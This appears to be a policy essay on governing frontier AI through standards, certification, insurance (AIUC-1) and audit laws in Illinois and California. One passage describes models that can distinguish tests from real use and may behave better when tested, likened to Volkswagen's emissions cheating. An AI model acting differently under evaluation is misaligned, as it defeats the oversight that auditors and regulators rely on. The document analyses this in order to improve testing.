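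Companies therefore gain by complying, and their customers quickly notice if they don't. A memory chip with the wrong timing will probably fail the computer maker's first tests. A charger with thin insulation, however, may work perfectly for years before it shocks somebody.

Safety also benefits people other than the buyer. Suppose better insulation adds $1 to the cost of a charger and prevents an average of $3 in fire damage, of which $0.50 would fall on the buyer and $2.50 on neighbours. The insulation is worth its cost, but a well-informed buyer who considers only their own losses would pay just $0.50 for it. The manufacturer would leave it out unless a law, an insurer or a large retailer required it.

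Roberts and Ziosi make the same distinction for AI. Companies need little encouragement to adopt standards that let their products work together, but they typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure to adopt standards that limit harm to others. Outside open-source models, they found little demand for technical standards for connecting advanced AI systems, because one company's model rarely has to work with another's.

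That has changed somewhat as companies have connected models to other software. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to link models to tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about five months, without a regulator having to ask. The speed of adoption is weak evidence of how readily the same companies would accept a costly safety test.

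This distinction weakens part of Mueller and Yoo's case, in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), for governing AI mainly through private standards. They point to the success of internet and mobile network standards, which companies must follow to connect. Cybersecurity, another of their examples, is closer to safety. They acknowledge that voluntary standards can lead to capture or a race to the bottom, but think that good institutional design and government support can manage these problems better than traditional regulation. For safety standards, that support would probably have to include some compulsion.

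Even JEDEC's standards can cause conflict, because companies that agree on the need for a standard may still fight over who profits from it. Rambus, which designs memory technology, attended JEDEC meetings in the early 1990s while seeking patents on features that later appeared in the association's standards. It then demanded royalties from chip makers. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2006 that Rambus had deceived the other members, but an appeal court overturned the ruling in 2008.

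### One model test for several countries

A CB Scheme for AI would let a developer have a model tested once and use the report in several countries. The participating governments would first agree on a test, for example of how much a model helps someone break into a computer network. An approved laboratory would run the test and describe the exact model, tools and safeguards used. Other countries would accept the report and add tests only for local differences, such as how well the safeguards work in Korean.

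This would save developers and governments a lot of duplicated work, and would especially help countries with few experts. It would also limit the number of outsiders who need access to an unreleased model.

Countries would still have to agree on what the result means. The CB Scheme can rely on IEC standards that limit how hot a charger's case may get. If two governments disagree about how much help with hacking a model may give, they could share the measurements but reach different decisions. Sharing measurements would still be useful and seems a more realistic first step than a shared pass mark. Government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore jointly tested one of Meta's models in 2024 as a research exercise, and issued no certificates.

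AI test reports would also be more sensitive. A charger's test report can go to a certifier abroad without endangering anyone, but a detailed report on how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could be dangerous. Laboratories might have to share scores and methods but withhold the successful prompts, which would make their work harder for peers to check.

A shared test makes compliance cheaper but doesn't create a reason to comply. Chargers already needed approval in many countries, so manufacturers had an incentive to join the CB Scheme. If no country requires AI models to be tested, a developer saves nothing by taking a test that every country accepts.

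### AIUC-1

Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched in July 2025 to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann contributed to AIUC's $15 million of initial funding. According to Reinsurance News, one founder was an early Anthropic employee and another had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

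AIUC writes the certification requirements, AIUC-1, with help from organisations including Stanford, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Sensiba says that more than 250 company security leaders belong to the consortium supporting AIUC-1, and that AIUC updates the text every quarter. AIUC-1 is a private scheme, not a standard in the ISO/IEC sense.

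An agent must meet more than 50 controls on security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and effects on society. It also faces thousands of simulated attacks and other difficult situations. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February. It collects evidence and writes the audit report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba has provisional approval to do the same work as Schellman. Schellman also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

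The companies certified so far include:

- ElevenLabs, which was also the first to take out a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026);
- UiPath, which sells office automation and used Schellman as its auditor, as UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* states;
- Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors;
- Cursor, a coding tool that added AIUC-1 to its list of certificates in August, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

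These companies sell agents for particular kinds of work, and their business customers may well ask for a certificate. Their adoption is weak evidence that a developer would submit a frontier model to the same process.

### Who loses money if the certificate is wrong

AIUC holds more roles than UL did before its separation. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, which an independent accreditation body does for ISO/IEC 42001. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit.

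Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because they would lose money if certified agents failed.

How much they would lose is less clear. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC earns a commission, partly dependent on results, on a partner insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk. If this is right, a bad year would reduce AIUC's income, but the insurer would pay most of the claims. The insurer would then have more reason than AIUC to demand strict tests, as the Chicago insurers did. It would be reassuring if the insurer could choose the auditor or order its own tests.

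Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) describes linking the price of insurance to test results. This should encourage companies to fix common problems. Insurers can learn how often a customer service agent gives a wrong refund and price insurance accordingly. Fire insurers similarly had many small fires to learn from.

This works less well for rare disasters. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's maximum cover is $50 million. Under a policy with that limit, a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $50 million. The insurer has little financial reason to pay for tests that would prevent only the larger loss, and the developer may not be able to pay for the rest of the damage.

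An unofficial online copy of AIUC-1 includes safeguards against cyber misuse and against chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But Zeltser warns that some of the controls on safety and societal effects depend on judgement, and that documents alone can satisfy them. A buyer concerned about those risks would have to ask what AIUC tested.

### What a sample can represent

A laboratory can test three chargers and draw conclusions about a million because the factory makes them all to the same design. Inspectors check that the factory keeps to that design. The certifier also keeps a list of important components, and the manufacturer normally needs the certifier's approval before replacing one.

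AI is easier to sample in one respect, because every exact copy of a model contains the same numbers, whereas two chargers from one factory always differ slightly. But customers use the model together with instructions, filters and tools, all of which affect what it does. If a developer offers ten optional tools, customers can combine them in 1,024 ways, which is more than anyone can test thoroughly, and changing the instructions adds further variations.

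Updates add to the problem. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, compared with yearly visits for ISO/IEC 42001. But if a company changes its agent every two weeks, about six versions will still reach customers between tests.

One proposed answer is continuous checking. HelmGuard, a London start-up, plans to have AI agents assess other agents while they work, according to Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026). HelmGuard sells this technology, and someone would have to verify that the checking agents are reliable. A simpler measure would copy the component list. The certificate would name the model version, tools and main safeguards, and the developer would have to repeat the relevant tests if any of them changed.

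Neither measure would be enough if the model behaved differently during testing. Researchers have found that some advanced models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Unlike a charger, a product controlled by software can also do this. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads, and US regulators made the deception public in 2015.

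Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model might learn to behave better in tests than in real use without anyone at the developer intending it. An honest declaration from the developer would therefore not rule this out. Testers could make their tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use. For the most dangerous capabilities, they may have no such records, because the tests are meant to find the problem before anyone has used the model that way.

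## Who writes and checks the rules for frontier AI

The developer of a frontier model usually decides which dangers to test for, how bad a result must be to delay a release, and which outsiders may check its work. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves all these decisions to the developer. Several other organisations now write rules or test models, but most depend on the developers for money or access to models.

### Rule-writers and evaluators

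The most specific rules are in developers' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework typically names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and lists the safeguards the developer will apply once a model reaches that threshold.

Senior managers have the final say. Ziosi and colleagues describe how this worked in the 2025 frameworks. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided whether some safeguards were sufficient, and shared their plans with the board. OpenAI made an internal Safety Advisory Group mainly responsible, with a board committee overseeing it. Most frameworks didn't make clear whether the people responsible would have enough staff and money.

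The frameworks also differ in what they let outsiders do. Some developers promise only to consult experts, while OpenAI's framework refers to tests by third parties. Some frameworks do go further than ISO's general risk standards in one respect, because they include procedures for reporting serious incidents, which those standards don't explicitly address.

Developers also write rules together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its member companies fund and govern it. MLCommons, whose broader membership includes chip makers and academics, produces benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method.

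The EU's Code of Practice is the main set of rules that developers did not control. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand people and organisations could comment. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers should have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

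The best-known outside evaluators are METR and two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI is part of a government department. CAISI belongs to NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both institutes test models before release under voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse or limit access without breaking a law.

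| Organisation | Who controls it | Who pays | Where its access or influence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety team | The developer | The developer | Direct access to the model |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Members choose to use its methods |
| MLCommons | A consortium of companies and researchers | Mainly member companies | Developers and buyers choose to use its benchmarks |
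| Drafters of the EU Code | Independent chairs chosen by the Commission | The EU | Developers sign voluntarily, but the Commission enforces the law behind the Code |
| UK AISI | British government | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| METR | Its own board | Donors | Developers' permission, for unreleased models |

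METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access. When it published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication because OpenAI had shared confidential information.

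The people who do this work also tend to know one another. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) notes that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR emerged and later joined the US institute, had also worked there. This doesn't show that anyone was biased. Most people with the necessary skills learned them at a developer, so excluding former employees would leave very few evaluators.

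### Settled matters and moving ones

Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should not try to "standardise the frontier". They distinguish "trailing-edge" matters, which people understand well enough to agree on, from "leading-edge" matters, where methods are still changing. They say ISO and similar bodies should standardise how a company manages its risks, and leave the details of testing to faster partners such as MLCommons and the government institutes.

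Their argument depends on a difference between AI and older products. Someone can build and test a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and required performance. A standard for frontier AI can require a test before release, but someone still has to specify the test, which may soon need replacing. If the specification is in a separate document, its writers can update it without reopening the standard.

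Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives:

- **New organisations could replace ISO.** This happened with the internet, where ISO's standards had little success and engineers preferred those of the Internet Engineering Task Force. But safety standards, unlike internet standards, need outside pressure to spread, so ISO's recognition by governments and its established certification processes are more useful here.
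- **ISO could make more use of its faster procedures.** Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow for AI and could weaken the consensus that gives ISO standards their credibility.

The interviews also suggest that ISO can't easily become both faster and more inclusive. Some participants said that newcomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. One estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, by which time a short project may be over.

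The division of labour seems sensible, but it could give developers more influence. Roberts and Ziosi observe that the faster organisations work more closely with advanced AI companies than ISO does. Suppose an ISO standard requires developers to test whether their models help with cyberattacks "by a recognised method", and an industry consortium supplies the method. The consortium's specification would then largely determine how safe a model has to be. If the consortium chooses an easy test, every model will pass, and nobody at ISO will have voted on the test.

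Government institutes would be more independent partners, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' ties to standards bodies appeared weak, while two consortia, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already had liaisons with SC 42. Without a deliberate effort to involve the institutes, ISO may end up relying mostly on industry.

ISO's fast routes also deserve more credit than Roberts and Ziosi give them. They are right that these routes allow less scrutiny than a full ISO project and so carry a greater risk of corporate capture. But under the 2026 rules, adopting an outside text still requires two votes by national bodies. If the alternative is to use a consortium's specification without a vote, the fast route offers more protection and adds only about 16 weeks.

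China has shown that a standards committee can write detailed tests quickly. Its rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a national committee had turned them into numerical requirements. According to Hadfield and Clark, a developer must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

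This was a national committee working under a government with clear demands, so it didn't need dozens of countries to agree. Checking whether a chatbot refuses a question is also much easier than finding out whether a determined expert could use it to design a weapon. Still, standards seem to be slow partly because many parties must agree, not only because the subject is difficult.

Hadfield and Clark have a different objection, which applies to both ISO and its partners. They argue that many decisions about AI concern values, and that neither engineers nor companies have the democratic authority to make them. For example, ISO's technical report on bias offers statistical measures, but courts decide discrimination cases by weighing evidence under the law. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that applying an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal in Britain. Even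 an old and well-studied problem like hiring bias can therefore be unsuitable for an international standard.

Mueller and Yoo would reply that critics should compare private standards with real regulation, not with an ideal no institution can achieve. They accept that detailed specifications go out of date faster and are harder to maintain centrally, which supports Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour. But they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation. A government institute that tests models without regulating them is a third option that avoids some of the problems of both.

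### Nine doublings

Speed matters in standard-setting because AI models are improving quickly. METR measures this progress by a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024.

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles nine times during a 36-month ISO project, becoming 512 times as long. If models could do one-hour tasks when the project began, their successors could do 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time work, when ISO published the standard.

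| Project | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest ISO timetable | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| Longest ISO timetable | 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |
| EN 18286, from first request to citation | 41 months | About 1,200 times | 58 times |

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, and the trend may not continue for three years. The measure itself also has several limits:

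- A 50% success rate is too low for most real work. The tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are much shorter.
- The tasks are mostly in software and related fields, with clear instructions and results that are easy to score. Real projects are usually messier.
- Estimates become unreliable when models can do nearly all the tasks in the test, because long tasks are expensive to create and to time with human workers.
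- Success in tests does not translate directly into useful work. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

A time horizon 512 times as long doesn't make a model 512 times as dangerous, because some harmful tasks may become possible after one doubling and others may depend on knowledge or equipment that the model lacks.

The calculation is a strong argument against putting a particular test or threshold in an ISO standard. It matters much less for a requirement that a named manager approve each release, which makes as much sense for a model that can work for 13 weeks as for one that can work for an hour. In this respect, the calculation supports Roberts and Ziosi.

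### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already required large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that under those laws developers describe their own commitments and have no duty to be audited.

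The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to hold a licence or accreditation. A general audit firm that has hired a few specialists could probably qualify.

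The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply, assess the developer's internal controls, name the audit staff and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

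These rules are stricter about disclosure than those for ISO/IEC 42001, where the audit report normally goes only to the client. But developers may redact trade secrets and security information, even from the version the state has a right to see, which could weaken the rules considerably.

The Act requires the framework to explain how the developer defines its thresholds and applies safeguards, but it doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied. If a framework requires two weeks of tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the developer stops after one, the auditor should report this. But if the framework requires only one week, the auditor may have nothing to report, even if experts consider that far too short.

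The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no settled standards or practices. The AI Audit Standards Board that Manheim and colleagues proposed could write them. Until somebody does, two competent auditors could reasonably check quite different things.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. The first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so the fines are unlikely to deter a large developer. A published report that the developer broke its own safety rules might deter it.

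The Act also lets developers comply by following federal rules, if those rules require equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. A voluntary agreement with the federal government would probably not qualify, because the federal document has to require the audits.

### Voluntary auditors in California

California chose to approve AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

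An organisation applying for designation under SB 813 must show its qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. As in Illinois, assessed companies may pay the organisation, but not on terms that depend on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity. Illinois has no similar procedure, so an auditor there could do poor work and keep its clients unless the clients or the public noticed.

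The law explicitly does not require developers to use a designated organisation. If a company does use one and someone later claims in court that its AI caused harm, the company can cite the audit, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies some reason to buy an audit, since it can help them much as complying with an ordinary standard can help in a negligence case.

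An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. The final law has no commission but requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know what auditors can realistically check, but they will also advise on who may audit their employers.

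### Can the auditors do the work?

Both laws address whether an auditor has the right expertise, but an auditor must also be able to test a frontier model safely. If an evaluator tests a model's hacking skills on a practice network that someone has accidentally connected to the internet, the model could attack real companies while following its instructions. An outside contractor can make this mistake as easily as a developer, so independence does not prevent it.

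A regulator could therefore require evaluators to show how they isolate a test, who watches it and how they would stop it. California's criteria could include this requirement, since the agency must already consider cybersecurity lapses. Illinois requires only that auditors be competent to perform the audit. An auditor there who reads records may not need to run dangerous tests, but would have to judge whether the developer ran its own tests safely.

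An annual audit also happens too rarely to cover every important decision. One remedy is to station outside evaluators at the company all year, as US regulators do with examiners at the largest banks. They could see a model before release and ask questions while staff still remember the answers. But they might come to see the developer's staff as colleagues. To limit this, the evaluators' employer could rotate them regularly, and the developer should not be able to remove them or control what they report.

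### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. This would combine the compulsion in Illinois's approach with the approval of auditors in California's. The system would regulate Anthropic, which did not exist when Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in 2019.

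Besides auditing, their private regulators could write requirements, monitor a company continuously and fine it. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave the methods to the regulators. A company could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and convenience. In principle they could not compete by being lenient, because a regulator whose clients had too many accidents would lose its licence.

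In the proposal's example for frontier AI, a government wants to reduce the risk that models help people make biological weapons, so it announces a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group issues the licences. At first it applies a general principle, that a test should justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not use the model to produce certain toxins. The group then examines the testing companies often and adds more precise criteria as it learns.

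| | Illinois | California | Hadfield and Clark's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody in advance | A state agency | A government licensing body |
| Must developers hire one? | Yes, if large | No | Yes |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor checks | The Act's requirements and the developer's own framework | Risks, by methods the auditor proposes and the agency considers | Whether the developer meets the regulator's requirements, which must achieve the government's outcome |
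| If the developer falls short | Civil penalty and a published report | Possibly a weaker defence in court | Penalties from the private regulator |
| If the auditor does poor work | No specific penalty | Loss of designation | Loss of licence |

The strongest part of this design is that the government would check the regulators against a public goal. But developers would still choose and pay their regulators, a conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed, so the government's checks would need to be very good.

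Those checks would be hardest for the most serious risks, because a government can't wait to see which testing company's clients contribute to a biological attack the way it can count car accidents. The expert group would instead have to judge the quality of the tests, which requires much of the skill that governments lack and that the proposal is meant to draw from the private sector. UK AISI and CAISI could provide some of that skill.

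The market may also be too small. Hadfield and Clark accept that a field needs enough business to support several regulators, and suggest limiting each regulator's market share. With five frontier developers and three testing companies, losing one client could be a disaster for a tester. A government might also hesitate to revoke a tester's licence, as prosecutors hesitated over KPMG, because only two testers would be left.

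The system would better suit common uses of AI, such as fraud detection in banks, because these uses have many customers and frequent, measurable failures. AIUC-1 is a small private version of the system, without the licence or the legal duty to take part.

### Safety institutes in international standards

Government institutes could also help write the standards that auditors use. Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that they are well placed to do so because they combine technical expertise with government authority. They also don't depend on selling standards, so they could publish their work for free.

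Fort compares three groups of countries that could cooperate through their institutes. The first is the EU and the ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, that signed a declaration on AI safety at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The table gives Fort's ratings.

| Group | Ability to respond quickly | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
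| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are Fort's judgements, but the basic trade-off is convincing. A small group of countries with similar values can agree on how much risk to accept, but other countries may not trust the result. The institutes could work in all three groups and keep their standards consistent, and Fort doesn't ask governments to choose just one.

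The last example is odd, though, because Fort reports that NIST listed interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers) among the topics that need more basic research before anyone standardises them. Giving it to the slowest group might prevent a premature standard, but a shared vocabulary for tests would be more useful now.

The proposal for the United States and China deserves more attention, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. Incident plans are a sensible starting point because each government wants to know quickly if an apparent attack was an accident caused by the other's AI system, and neither has to reveal how it trains its models. Agreeing on thresholds would be harder, since each might suspect the other of setting them to slow its rival's companies.

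The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes a similar case for cooperation. Published in November, it was led jointly by a researcher from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and one from the University of Cambridge. It calls for countries to coordinate their model evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence, and to verify whether developers keep their safety commitments. These measures would need fewer shared institutions than the system of certified jurisdictions that Trager and colleagues proposed.

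The report also assesses how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Many countries would therefore need to build a domestic reporting system before carrying out even the incident plans that Fort considers suitable for early cooperation.

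The report's contributors include BSI, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but no large American model developer. The report does not represent any government's position, and it excludes military uses, where the United States and China have the most reason to distrust each other.
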